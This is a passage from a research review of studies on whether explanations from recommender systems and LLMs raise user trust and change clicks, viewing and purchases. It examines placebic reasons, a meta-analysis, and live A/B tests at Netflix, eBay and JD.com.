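When an explanation shows a customer that her recommendations are based on sleeping bags she bought as a wedding present, she may be able to mark the purchase as a gift. If the recommendations then improve, she has a reason to rely on the system even though it was wrong, because she can correct its mistakes.

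An explanation gives users control only if it names data that affected the recommendation and if correcting that data changes what the system does. Even when the explanation is faithful, removing one purchase changes little if other purchases support the same recommendation. With a post-hoc explanation, a user might remove a purchase that the recommender never used, and feel in control when they are not.

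If this argument is right, trust depends on whether corrections work, so it should develop over repeated use. Few researchers have tested this, and Jannach and colleagues found little work on letting users correct a system. The closest evidence comes from a game-like experiment in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025). Participants were more accepting of a deliberately less accurate system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The study relied on self-reported trust and had a moderately sized sample.

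It makes sense for people to accept a worse system if they can get better advice by challenging it. Otherwise, feeling in control has only made them more tolerant of a poor system.

### Any reason at all

The last argument does not depend on what the explanation says. It is based on a photocopier experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz ran at a university library in New York and reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

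| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but didn't increase agreement to big ones. They concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without paying attention to what the reason is. When the favour takes more effort, they start to think about the reason.

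The famous part of this result depends on very few people. For the small request, 9 of the 15 people given no reason agreed, compared with 14 of the 15 given the empty reason. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the small and big favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and the empty reason had a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. Gelman also complained that popular accounts present "because" as a magic word and leave out the big favours, for which the empty reason had no effect.

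Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, approached people at copying machines and found that the content of the reason mattered. Fewer people gave way when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Further studies did not reproduce the original pattern. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one most readers remember.

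Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. In it, the empty reason raised agreement by a sizeable 0.67 standard deviations, though 34 of the 163 participants were excluded. Two looser replications found smaller effects.

Heino and colleagues then ran their own trial with 280 Finnish students who had agreed to wear activity monitors for a week. Half received daily text reminders that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", and half received plain reminders. The median student wore the monitor for 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The students had already agreed to help, and some may not have read the messages, but the text reminders are still more like a shop's explanation than a stranger's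 request at a photocopier is.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a recommender. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a nutrition app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

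Two of the ten people who received no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who received empty explanations and all ten of those who received real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. Another problem is that one of the empty explanations included a meaningful claim, that the recommended meal would give the best result. Only the reason given, that the algorithm had calculated it, was empty. People who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother.

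Later studies offer less evidence that empty reasons help. Ooge and colleagues told one group of pupils only that an exercise was what the algorithm had calculated, and those pupils trusted the system no more than pupils who got no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ran a similar test with about 100 people who were learning chess tactics. Some received an empty reason for each suggested move ("This move is the most advantageous") and others a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The researchers expected both kinds to raise satisfaction, but neither did. In a later test without help, people who had received useful reasons scored higher than those who had received empty ones. The satisfaction result may not apply to trust, and the explanations briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed people.

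Most studies cannot show whether explanations raise trust because of their content or just because they are there, since they include no group given empty explanations. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), for instance, compared explanations written as rules, drawn as pictures and put into ordinary language. Participants reported more trust with all three, but the study had no empty version for comparison.

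### What should happen when the advice is bad

If people use explanations to check advice, explanations should lower their trust when the advice is bad, because the evidence will look weak. If any explanation persuades people, explanations should raise their trust by about the same amount whether the advice is good or bad. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing a system that is often wrong.

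Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's judgements of LLM answers to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and so knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the question and the answer. A second also read a post-hoc argument for the answer, and a third read arguments on both sides. A fourth saw the LLM's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and a fifth saw a summary of the trace.

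The figures for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy scores that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but the effect they measured seems milder. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5. This difference suggests that people responded to more than the presence of a reason, although good checking should have lowered acceptance of wrong answers. The 5-point increase amounts to only about five judgments in each group, so it may be due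 to chance.

Only presenting arguments on both sides clearly moved people in the right direction for both kinds of answer. Shops rarely give arguments against products they recommend. Exam questions also have correct answers, so bad advice is easier to define for them than for products such as tents.

### When users look at explanations

Checking and correcting both depend on people reading the explanation, whereas an empty reason might build trust even if people only glance at it. In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations* (2023), Tran, Felfernig and colleagues measured how often people chose to see an explanation. Their 553 participants each received a recommendation for a restaurant, a holiday tour or a place to live, with an optional button marked "Why this restaurant?" or similar. Between 56% and 71% pressed it, depending on the product and the type of explanation.

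People may want more explanation when more is at stake, but the evidence is mixed. In Pu and Chen's survey, people said they wanted a short sentence about a film or book but more detail about a car or house. Tran and colleagues found no significant difference in how often explanations were viewed between people choosing a restaurant and people choosing a home for the next couple of years.

Whether people opened an explanation may have been related to how they rated the recommendation, though the link was not statistically significant for any product. For homes, 79% of people who gave the recommendation 2 stars out of 5 opened the explanation, compared with 61% of those who gave it 5. For restaurants, the pattern was reversed, at 53% and 64%. Tran and colleagues suggest that people investigate a disappointing suggestion when the decision is important, and otherwise just look for confirmation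 of one they like. Investigating would help them catch errors, while looking for confirmation would mostly reassure them.

The share of people who look at the explanation is probably lower in a real shop. Nearly all the participants were students earning course credit, and no one was spending their own money. Even in an experiment, some people skip the explanation. One pupil in Ooge and colleagues' study admitted to not really having read it.

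### Whether explanations should raise trust

Rudin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, object to the idea that making a model understandable should create trust. Understanding a model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may find good reasons not to. On this view Jane's explanation succeeded, even though it would count as a failure in a study that measures only increases in trust.

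The usual reply is that a system has to be used before it can help anyone. Pu and Chen say an important goal of any recommender in online shopping is to convince people to buy the items it suggests. Users can also lose out when they distrust a system, as the paper-mill operators did when they rejected useful controllers. Herlocker and colleagues listed both acceptance and the user's freedom to doubt as benefits, but didn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

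Using explanations to raise trust makes sense when a system is good and people underrate it. Palod and colleagues argue that this was usually true of earlier AI, which was often reliable within a narrow field but hard to understand, so researchers reasonably looked for explanations that would raise trust. LLMs have the opposite problem because they readily produce fluent explanations whether or not the answer is right. Explanations that raise trust further don't help users who already believe LLMs too easily.

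## Effects on the trust that users report

On average, people report slightly more trust in an AI system when its output comes with an explanation. But the effect varies so much between studies that the average is of little use for predicting the effect in any particular product.

### The average effect

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 candidates, that covered AI systems in general, not only recommenders. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2.

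Squaring the correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust gives 0.038, which means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with variation in explainability. The other 96% comes from other things that affect people's answers, such as how good the system is, how trusting they are and how carefully they read the questions.

Even at a 4% share, the effect may be large enough to notice. If the whole correlation came from experiments that split people equally into groups with and without explanations, it would correspond to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. On a five-point trust scale with a standard deviation of one point, explanations would add 0.4 points. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw explanations would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

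Atf and Lewis give a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218 for the average across 90 studies. The interval is narrow because that many studies give a fairly precise estimate of the average, but it describes only the average. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results was beyond what chance would produce (a measure called I squared), so most of the disagreement reflects real differences in the systems, the people or the methods.

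The estimated spread of the true correlations around their average is more useful to a designer. The variance is 0.009, so the standard deviation is about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 × 0.095 of the average, or between about 0.01 and 0.38. A company that adds explanations to its shop could therefore get almost no extra trust or nearly twice the average effect.

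Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The correlation is 0.196 in a table and 0.194 in the text, the upper end of the interval is 0.218 in one place and 0.210 in another, and the Z score (the estimate divided by its standard error) is given as both 17.126 and 7.68. The first figures in each pair are consistent with one another, since 0.196 ÷ 17.126 gives a standard error of 0.0114 and so an interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A Z score of 7.68 would imply an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.24, which matches neither version. The correlation would be clearly above zero either way, so these look like reporting errors that don't change the main finding.

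Atf and Lewis also call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. Researchers often treat correlations of 0.1 as small and 0.3 as medium, so "weak" is closer. Atf and Lewis say they excluded only those qualitative studies "that did not report statistical indicators", which may explain why they still count 30 studies with qualitative measures of trust. It is still hard to see how to convert interviews and rating scales to a common measure and average them.

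More basically, a correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust. Someone who already likes a system may both trust it more and feel that they understand it better. Several experiments have found this pattern when they separated people's sense of understanding a system from whether it had given them an explanation.

### Why other reviews found mixed results

According to Manderlier and colleagues, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveyed 97 user studies and concluded that explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding but had inconsistent effects on trust.

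Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, reviewed 124 papers on recommender explanations from 2017 to 2022, which contained 158 user studies. They judged a meta-analysis impossible because researchers had no common standard for evaluating explanations. Papers often named and defined the effects inconsistently, so the reviewers worked out what each study had measured from the questions participants had answered, when they could find them.

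If the average effect is small, you would expect mixed results. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 30 in each group, the chance is about one in three. Even if explanations raised trust by the same amount everywhere, many small studies would miss the effect, and a reviewer who counted significant results would conclude that it was inconsistent. But chance can't be the only reason for the mixed results, given the I squared of 78%.

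For a shop, the range of effects is a better guide than the average, because the average comes from Atf and Lewis, who pooled studies of AI in general. Wardatzky and colleagues could not pool the studies of recommenders.

### Early experiments, 2006 to 2016

The experiments that shaped this field were small, and they did not all compare explanations with no explanations. In a 2005 experiment, published in 2006, Pu and Chen had 72 people try two pages for choosing a laptop or a digital camera. Each page showed 25 products, with the most popular at the top. One page was a ranked list with a "why" note for each product, explaining how it compared with the top one. The other sorted the remaining products into four groups by how they differed from the top one. Each person used both pages, one for laptops and the other for cameras.

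| Average result | Grouped page | List with "why" notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 2.75 |
| Intention to return (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| Perceived effort (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.10 |
| Time to choose (minutes) | 2.62 | 2.60 |

The differences in the three ratings are very unlikely to be due to chance. People felt that the grouped page took less effort, although they spent the same time on it as on the other page. The experiment shows that layout matters, but it can't show whether explanations raise trust, because both pages had them.

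It is also doubtful that the ratings measured trust. Pu and Chen assessed competence with two statements, one about feeling comfortable with the page and one about comparing products efficiently. A person could agree with both and still suspect the shop of recommending a laptop because it is the most profitable.

Wang and Benbasat's 2007 experiment came closer to measuring trust because it measured beliefs in competence, benevolence and integrity separately. They tested three types of explanation in a shopping recommender. "How" explanations, which described the reasoning behind a recommendation, raised belief in competence and benevolence. "Why" explanations, which gave the purpose of the program's questions, raised belief in benevolence. "Trade-off" explanations, which helped customers weigh one feature against another, raised belief in integrity. These results support the idea that customers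 judge a provider by what it tells them.

In 2008, Cramer and colleagues tested a program that recommended works of art. People who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but making it transparent had no direct effect on trust, according to *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019). Cramer and colleagues suggested that transparency also shows people where a system falls short of their preferences, which could cancel out its benefits. The experiment had only 60 participants, about 20 for each of three versions of the program. This gave it roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so its null result is weak evidence against a small benefit.

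Kizilcec's 2016 study, *How Much Information?*, suggested that the effect of an explanation on trust depends on whether the result surprises the user. Students on an online course graded each other's work, and software then adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Adding detail about the calculation removed that benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference.

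If the same is true of shopping, an explanation would affect trust most when the suggestion seems odd, such as a tent for someone who hates camping, and little when it already looks sensible.

### Recent experiments

In *Tell Me Why (I Want It That Way)*, Züllig, Bohnen and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with justifications in an online experiment with 531 participants and found that explanations raised trust more. Researchers who separate the two usually define an explanation as a description of how the system arrived at an item, and a justification as only giving reasons to like it.

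Züllig and colleagues also tested basing these messages on customer reviews. The reviews made people more willing to use the system and follow its recommendations, but did not make them trust it more. A shop could therefore increase sales with review-based messages without increasing customers' trust in its recommender.

In their film study of LLM-written explanations, Manderlier and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the system more "thanks to the explanation". The typical answer was positive whether the explanation was based on the model, the person's favourite films or both. The differences between the three types were not statistically significant (p = 0.078, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8% of the time).

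One group in that study saw only the recommended film and its synopsis. That group did not answer the trust question, so the study can't show whether explanations raised trust. All four groups rated the films, and their ratings were almost the same (p = 0.643), so the explanations evidently didn't make people like the recommended films more.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found a much larger effect for answers from an LLM that first searches for relevant documents. They showed participants pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from an LLM that had consulted no documents. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

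Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons when shown links from individual statements to their sources, in 23 when shown a list of sources, and in 19 when shown a note about missing information.

The explanations worked partly because they nearly told people which answer to choose. The worse answer carried a warning, such as that it had "no traceable origin". Few shops would attach a warning like that to a product they want to sell. The 300 comparisons also came from only 21 people, six of whom made 180 of them.

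In 45% of comparisons, participants did not favour the better answer, even with the warnings. Their comments show that they often preferred an answer because it was clearer, gave examples or offered practical steps. An LLM can easily produce a poor answer with all of these features.

### When the shopping assistant is wrong

In an August 2026 study in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*, Abbas, Junaid and Smerat tested how wrong advice from an AI shopping assistant affects trust. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study's methods and results. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then had 590 people in 15 European countries read a short story in which an assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented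 information. Some participants also saw a message intended to make the system more transparent.

People who read about the invented information felt much more strongly that the assistant had failed to meet their expectations, with an average score of 4.48 compared with 2.18. This score measures disappointment rather than trust. However, people who felt let down were more sceptical, thought the AI less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product.

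Once the researchers controlled for the change in trust, the error had no significant direct effect on these intentions. This is consistent with errors reducing sales by damaging trust, but it doesn't prove it. Participants reported their trust and intentions in the same survey, and a general dislike of the assistant could have lowered both.

People who saw the transparency message were about as disappointed by the wrong advice as people who did not. Yet people who *felt* that the system was transparent reacted differently to the error. Cramer and colleagues had found the same difference between offering transparency and perceiving it 18 years earlier. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlation of 0.2, because researchers who ask people how understandable a system seems may find a link with trust that a shop could not reproduce by adding explanations.

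Kizilcec's students, by contrast, did regain trust after an explanation. A disappointing grade can still be correct, and an explanation can show why, but a false product specification remains false however it is explained. This fits the interviews, in which consumers said they cared less about apologies and broad explanations than about changes that would prevent another error.

### Differences between users, products and stakes

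Researchers know little about who responds to explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues found 24 results on whether a personal characteristic changed an explanation's effect on trust, and 12 of them showed a difference. If these characteristics never mattered, only about one result in 20 would be significant by chance, so some of the differences are probably real. But four of the 12 came from a single study of people in different countries, and researchers may be more likely to report a result when it shows a difference.

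The results were consistent for a few user characteristics. In every study that tested them, decision-making style and social awareness affected trust, though almost all of these studies concerned recommendations of places such as hotels. Experience with the type of product, technical expertise and enjoyment of hard thinking made no difference in the few studies that tested them.

The participants were also unlike the general public. In most studies, their average age was between 20 and 40, and the studies that described education in detail mainly recruited people who had a degree or were studying for one. Of the 7,646 participants whose country Wardatzky and colleagues could identify, 44% lived in the United States. Researchers recorded age in 114 studies but analysed its effect in only four.

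The type of question also seems to matter. Some of Łajewska and Balog's participants said that sources made figures more believable, but dismissed sources for matters of opinion. A customer choosing a tent, for example, might want evidence that it is waterproof, but whether its colour is nice is a matter of taste.

Films may be a weak test of explanations for a similar reason. Manderlier and colleagues point out that titles, pictures and synopses already tell people a lot about a film, and they expect explanations to matter more for jobs, education or medical decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) offers some support from medicine. Its participants looked for brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients. Their average trust in the AI was 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. They rated their confidence in their own manual work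 at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the AI with explanations.

The study also found signs that one participant's trust was misplaced, as they performed poorly despite relying on the system's explanations. Higher stakes may make people value an explanation more without making them better at judging it. But comparing a medical study with a film study can't isolate the effect of stakes, because the users, systems and questions all differ.

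### What trust questionnaires measure

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure trust. Manderlier and colleagues used a single statement, while one questionnaire for automated systems has 19 items covering reliability, predictability, the person's general tendency to trust, familiarity with such systems and attitudes to their engineers. With a single item, no other answers offset a misreading or a careless click, and researchers can't check whether people answer related questions similarly.

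Using more questions to measure trust helps only if the questions are about trust. Answers to Pu and Chen's two competence questions agreed well with each other, but both questions were about how easy the page was to use. Perceived competence also correlated at 0.78 with intention to return and at −0.83 with perceived effort. Correlations this strong suggest that people were largely expressing one overall opinion of the page. A detailed questionnaire can also produce misleading results if researchers combine its parts, as Ooge and colleagues did when they counted perceived transparency towards trust.

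The wording of a questionnaire item can also suggest the answer. "Thanks to the explanation, I trust the system more" assumes that the explanation increased trust. Users can only disagree, whether their trust fell or stayed the same. People who saw no explanation can't answer, so researchers lose their comparison group. A neutral statement such as "I trust this system to recommend films I will like" would avoid both problems.

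Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find. Pu and Chen told people that their task was to decide which of two pages was more helpful. Łajewska and Balog asked people the same question twice and changed only the explanations in between, which hints that the second answer should differ. Manderlier and colleagues gave each person only one type of explanation, arguing that asking people to compare several implies that some must be better.

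Most of these experiments also took place in a single sitting, whereas customers learn over months whether a shop's suggestions are any good. The effect of an explanation could grow as people see that it is accurate, or fade as they get used to it. Fading seems quite possible with LLM-written text, since some participants in Manderlier and colleagues' study found the explanations repetitive after only three films.

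Finally, participants rarely had anything to lose. In Pu and Chen's study, they chose a laptop they would buy "if given the opportunity", and in the study by Abbas and colleagues, they read about a purchase in a story. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, so these studies measured how much people expected to trust a system if they were vulnerable to it.

Researchers can measure trust without questionnaires by observing how often people follow a system's advice. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* calls this "observed trust". It also reports that some researchers instead treat such agreement as a sign of how persuasive the system's explanations are, because people may follow advice whether or not it is correct.

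## Effects on clicks, viewing and purchases

Companies that run recommenders can watch what people do instead of asking them. In an A/B test, a live service randomly assigns its users to different versions, for example one with explanations and one without. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance can be attributed to the versions. People who don't know they are in a test also can't try to please the researchers.

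An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. If the version with explanations also shows different products or has a new layout, the test can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of those other changes.

A click does not measure trust, because a shopper who clicks on a recommended tent may believe the recommendation, doubt it and want to check, or just like the photograph. Clicking also carries almost no risk, so it takes little willingness to be vulnerable. Buying the tent comes closer to showing trust because it puts money at risk. Zhang and Chen point out that live services can collect only a few kinds of information, which makes persuasiveness the easiest quality of an explanation to test.

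### Netflix's test of LLM-written explanations

Netflix tested explanations on tens of millions of its mobile app users, as Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. Each explanation links a recommended title to something the user has already watched. One describes a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*".

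Netflix produced hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, too many for people to check, so it used LLMs to screen them:

1. An LLM writes an explanation from the details of the recommended title and of one or two others, in a style meant for a particular group of users.
2. Three LLM judges each apply one criterion. They pass or fail the explanation and give a reason.
3. If any judge fails it, the first LLM receives the reason and tries again, up to three times.
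4. If the explanation still fails, Netflix drops it and shows the title without one.
5. A separate model picks the best-fitting explanation of a title for each member.

Over 75% of the explanations passed. Netflix keeps the exact criteria secret, but Kong and colleagues say that explanations must be accurate, specific to the title and free of sensitive or offensive content. More retries would have helped only a little. In a trial where four LLMs wrote explanations, the three strong ones made at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four retries, while the weak one still passed less than half the time after twelve.

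To train the judges, Netflix's writing experts drew up guidelines, and people labelled about 900 explanations as good or bad, writing a reason for each bad label. Another LLM then revised the judges' instructions whenever a judge disagreed with the human label or rejected a bad explanation for the wrong reason. The second case mattered because the writing LLM would then try to fix the wrong thing. The scoring gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones.

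During the test, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations a week. The judges never scored more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. The raters still found problems that these scores did not reflect, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings.

The test ran for five weeks and compared members who saw the explanations with members who saw none. Explanations shifted viewing by 0.2% towards titles that members had not watched before and raised the number of sessions with a successful play by 0.3%, both in relative terms. If 5,000 of every 10,000 sessions would have led to a play without explanations, explanations would have raised that number to 5,015.

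Kong and colleagues consider changes of this size meaningful for a single feature, and 15 extra sessions in 10,000 is a large total on a service the size of Netflix. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.05), so they are probably real. However, the researchers reported only the measures they judged most relevant to helping members discover titles. If they also looked at many others, one or two results could have reached significance by chance.

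Trust is one of the explanations' stated aims, and Netflix drops doubtful ones partly to protect it, but the paper reports no measure of trust. The closest evidence is that no users complained about the explanations' quality, which would also be true if most users never read them.

The paper also does not report checking whether the explanations matched the ranking model's reasons for recommending a title. The judges saw the explanation and the details of the titles it mentioned, so they could catch a false comparison but could not tell whether it was why the model recommended the title. Netflix wrote the explanations for each title before matching them to members, so many people could see the same one.

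Even the small gains may not come from giving a reason, because the sentence about the holiday romance also tells members what kind of film it is. The test had no third group that saw a plain description of each title, so it can't separate the effect of the comparison from that of the description.

### Explanations that come with different products

eBay's test produced much larger gains, but it changed more than the explanations. In *Enabling Explainable Recommendation in E-commerce with LLM-powered Product Knowledge Graph*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how they used an LLM to build a product knowledge graph, which is a database of products and the links between them. They gave the LLM the title of a sneaker and asked for related products, each with a reason of no more than five words, such as "similar style".

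The researchers then had an LLM score each suggestion from 1 to 10 and removed those below 6. The LLM also checked the reasons, judged about 28% of them imprecise and supplied better ones. Because the LLM had suggested products from its general knowledge, a program matched each suggestion to the eBay product with the most similar title.

The test took place in a panel that opened when a shopper added a sneaker to a watchlist. The click-through rate (the share of displays that led to a click) was 5.91% higher than with the existing version, and the conversion rate (the share that led to a purchase) was 7.20% higher. Total clicks rose by 5.19% and advertising revenue by 10.84%.

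The existing version chose products by collaborative filtering and title similarity, and labelled them with a category such as "Men's Athletic Shoes". The new version chose products from the knowledge graph, labelled them with reasons such as "Same Brand", and could also offer the same sneaker from another seller. A shopper who has just saved a pair of shoes has an obvious interest in a second offer for them, regardless of its label.

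Suppose the old products with category labels get 100 clicks, and the new products with reasons get about 106 from the same number of displays. If the new products would also have got 106 clicks with category labels, the reasons had no effect. If they would have got 100, the reasons caused the whole increase, and if they would have got 110, the reasons reduced clicks. To find out, eBay would have needed at least one more group that saw the new products with category labels.

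Wang and colleagues credit both the better choice of products and the explanations, but their results are equally consistent with the explanations having had no effect. The old labels were also a poor comparison, because they were fixed texts that didn't always match the products below them.

The same problem affects an earlier test on a shopping site, described in *Learning Item-Interaction Embeddings for User Recommendations* (2018). The new version split one panel of recommendations into two, partly to make the recommendations easier to explain. One of the new panels, headed "Inspired by what you've viewed", had a click-through rate 4.1% higher than the old panel's. The new version also selected and ordered the products differently. According to the paper, these factors confound the comparison, and the results needed more data to reach statistical significance.

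### Specific reasons compared with a stock phrase

A live test of the explicit factor model, the 2014 recommender that links some of its numbers to product features named in reviews, came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Zhang's thesis describes an add-on for the Sogou web browser that showed four recommendations while people looked at electronics on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The test randomly divided users into three groups. The first saw a reason based on a product feature, along with a word cloud of praise and complaints from reviews. The second saw only "people also viewed", and the third saw no explanation.

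| | Feature and word cloud | "People also viewed" | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views of recommendations | 15,933 | 11,483 | 17,265 |
| Clicks | 691 | 370 | 552 |
| Click-through rate | 4.34% | 3.22% | 3.20% |

To make the groups comparable, the researchers counted only the 944 products that all three groups had seen as recommendations. People who saw the feature-based reasons clicked about 36% more often than people who saw none, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.041). The stock phrase made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that any reason will persuade people, at least for a phrase that shoppers have seen many times.

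The word cloud gave the first group far more information about each product, so the stated reason may have contributed little to the result.

The 36% increase also comes from an unusual group of users. The researchers chose people who had written more than ten reviews and counted only those who moved the mouse over a recommendation, which made the explanation appear. Everyone counted therefore had a chance to read the explanation, but the figure leaves out users who ignored the recommendations. If only one user in 50 looked and the rest behaved as before, a 36% increase among those who looked would be an increase of about 0.7% overall. Netflix's result is an average over all members in the test, whether or not they read anything, so the two tests may disagree less than they appear to.

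In a second test, the add-on either recommended or advised against buying the product the user was already looking at, and only one of two groups saw the reasons. The shop's security prevented the researchers from seeing payments, so they recorded how often people added the product to their cart.

| Share added to cart | With reasons | Without reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products the program recommended | 7.1% | 3.8% |
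| Products it advised against | 2.5% | 16.4% |
| All products | 6.4% | 5.1% |

People were much more likely to follow the program's advice when it gave reasons. Giving reasons also reduced purchases of some products, an effect that few shops would want but a browser company can accept.

Zhang and Chen treat this agreement as a measure of effectiveness, but it fits persuasiveness better because nobody recorded whether the products turned out to be good. Oddly, people who were shown no reasons added products the program advised against about four times as often as products it recommended. The program may have steered people away from popular but poor products, or away from products that suited them.

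### "People who like this" compared with "similar to this"

Recommenders often use data about both customers and products, so a company can describe the same recommendation as "people who like this also like" or "similar to this". Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, compared the two descriptions. They expected the first to attract more clicks because it suggests that other people with the customer's tastes have already approved the item.

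Researchers tested two headings for recommended articles with a company that sends articles about social science research to its subscribers on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Every weekday for 31 days, the end of the main article recommended two older ones, one under "People who like this article also like" and the other under "More analyses of scientific research". Of the main article's readers, 0.72% clicked on the article under the first heading and 0.51% clicked on the one under the second.

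The main articles had about 3,000 readers each, so the difference is about six extra readers per recommended article. Both recommendations appeared together, so some of those readers may have picked one article instead of the other. The experiment therefore can't show that the wording increased total clicks.

Gai and Klesse could not assign individual readers to different versions, so they randomly assigned articles to the two descriptions. Each description had only 31 articles, so a few attractive titles could affect the averages. They left out one article with a click rate of 19%, although including it would have made the difference between the descriptions larger.

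The second experiment, 14 months later, was less convincing. It ran for 33 days with 66 new articles and replaced the category label with "Similar to this article". The click rates were 1.01% for "people who like this" and 0.88% for "similar". The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the articles' year of publication (p = 0.015, compared with 0.075 before). They again left out one article, this time from the "similar" group, with a click rate of 24%. With it included, "similar" had the higher click rate, but the difference was far from significant.

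The researchers had also matched the recommended articles to the main ones at random. The explanation "People who like this article also like" was therefore not based on any data about what readers liked, yet it attracted more clicks in the first experiment.

Four further experiments, with online participants, showed when the advantage shrinks or reverses:

- **Experience.** In an online museum with 403 participants, people who never visited art museums were about 8 percentage points more likely to look at a recommended painting when the label mentioned other people's tastes. For people who often visited museums, the wording made no clear difference. Among frequent visitors to bookshops, "customers who like this" did worse than "similar book", even when those customers were of the same gender.
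- **An unattractive starting point.** The label "customers who viewed this book also viewed" helped only when people found the first book attractive. For very unattractive books it may even have put people off, but that evidence was weak.
- **Different people.** Participants aged 25 or over became less interested in a book when they learned that the other customers were 18 to 24. Their intention to click was 0.89 points lower on a ten-point scale than with "similar to this item". Showing that nearly all the other customers were of the opposite gender also reduced clicks.

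These findings support Gai and Klesse's account, because mentioning other people should help only if the customer thinks those people's tastes are relevant. Many people also seem to pay little attention to explanations. In one of the book experiments, 133 of the 360 participants could not remember which label they had seen. When the researchers included these participants in the analysis, the effect of the first book's attractiveness was no longer significant, though the effect of the age difference remained.

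### Steering people towards sustainable choices

A company can also use explanations to favour some recommendations over others. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose either an instant coffee or a hotel. Participants first listed the features they wanted. The system then offered four options that matched them about equally well, two of which had a sustainability feature such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate.

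An LLM wrote an explanation for every option, and the groups differed in what it wrote about the sustainable ones:

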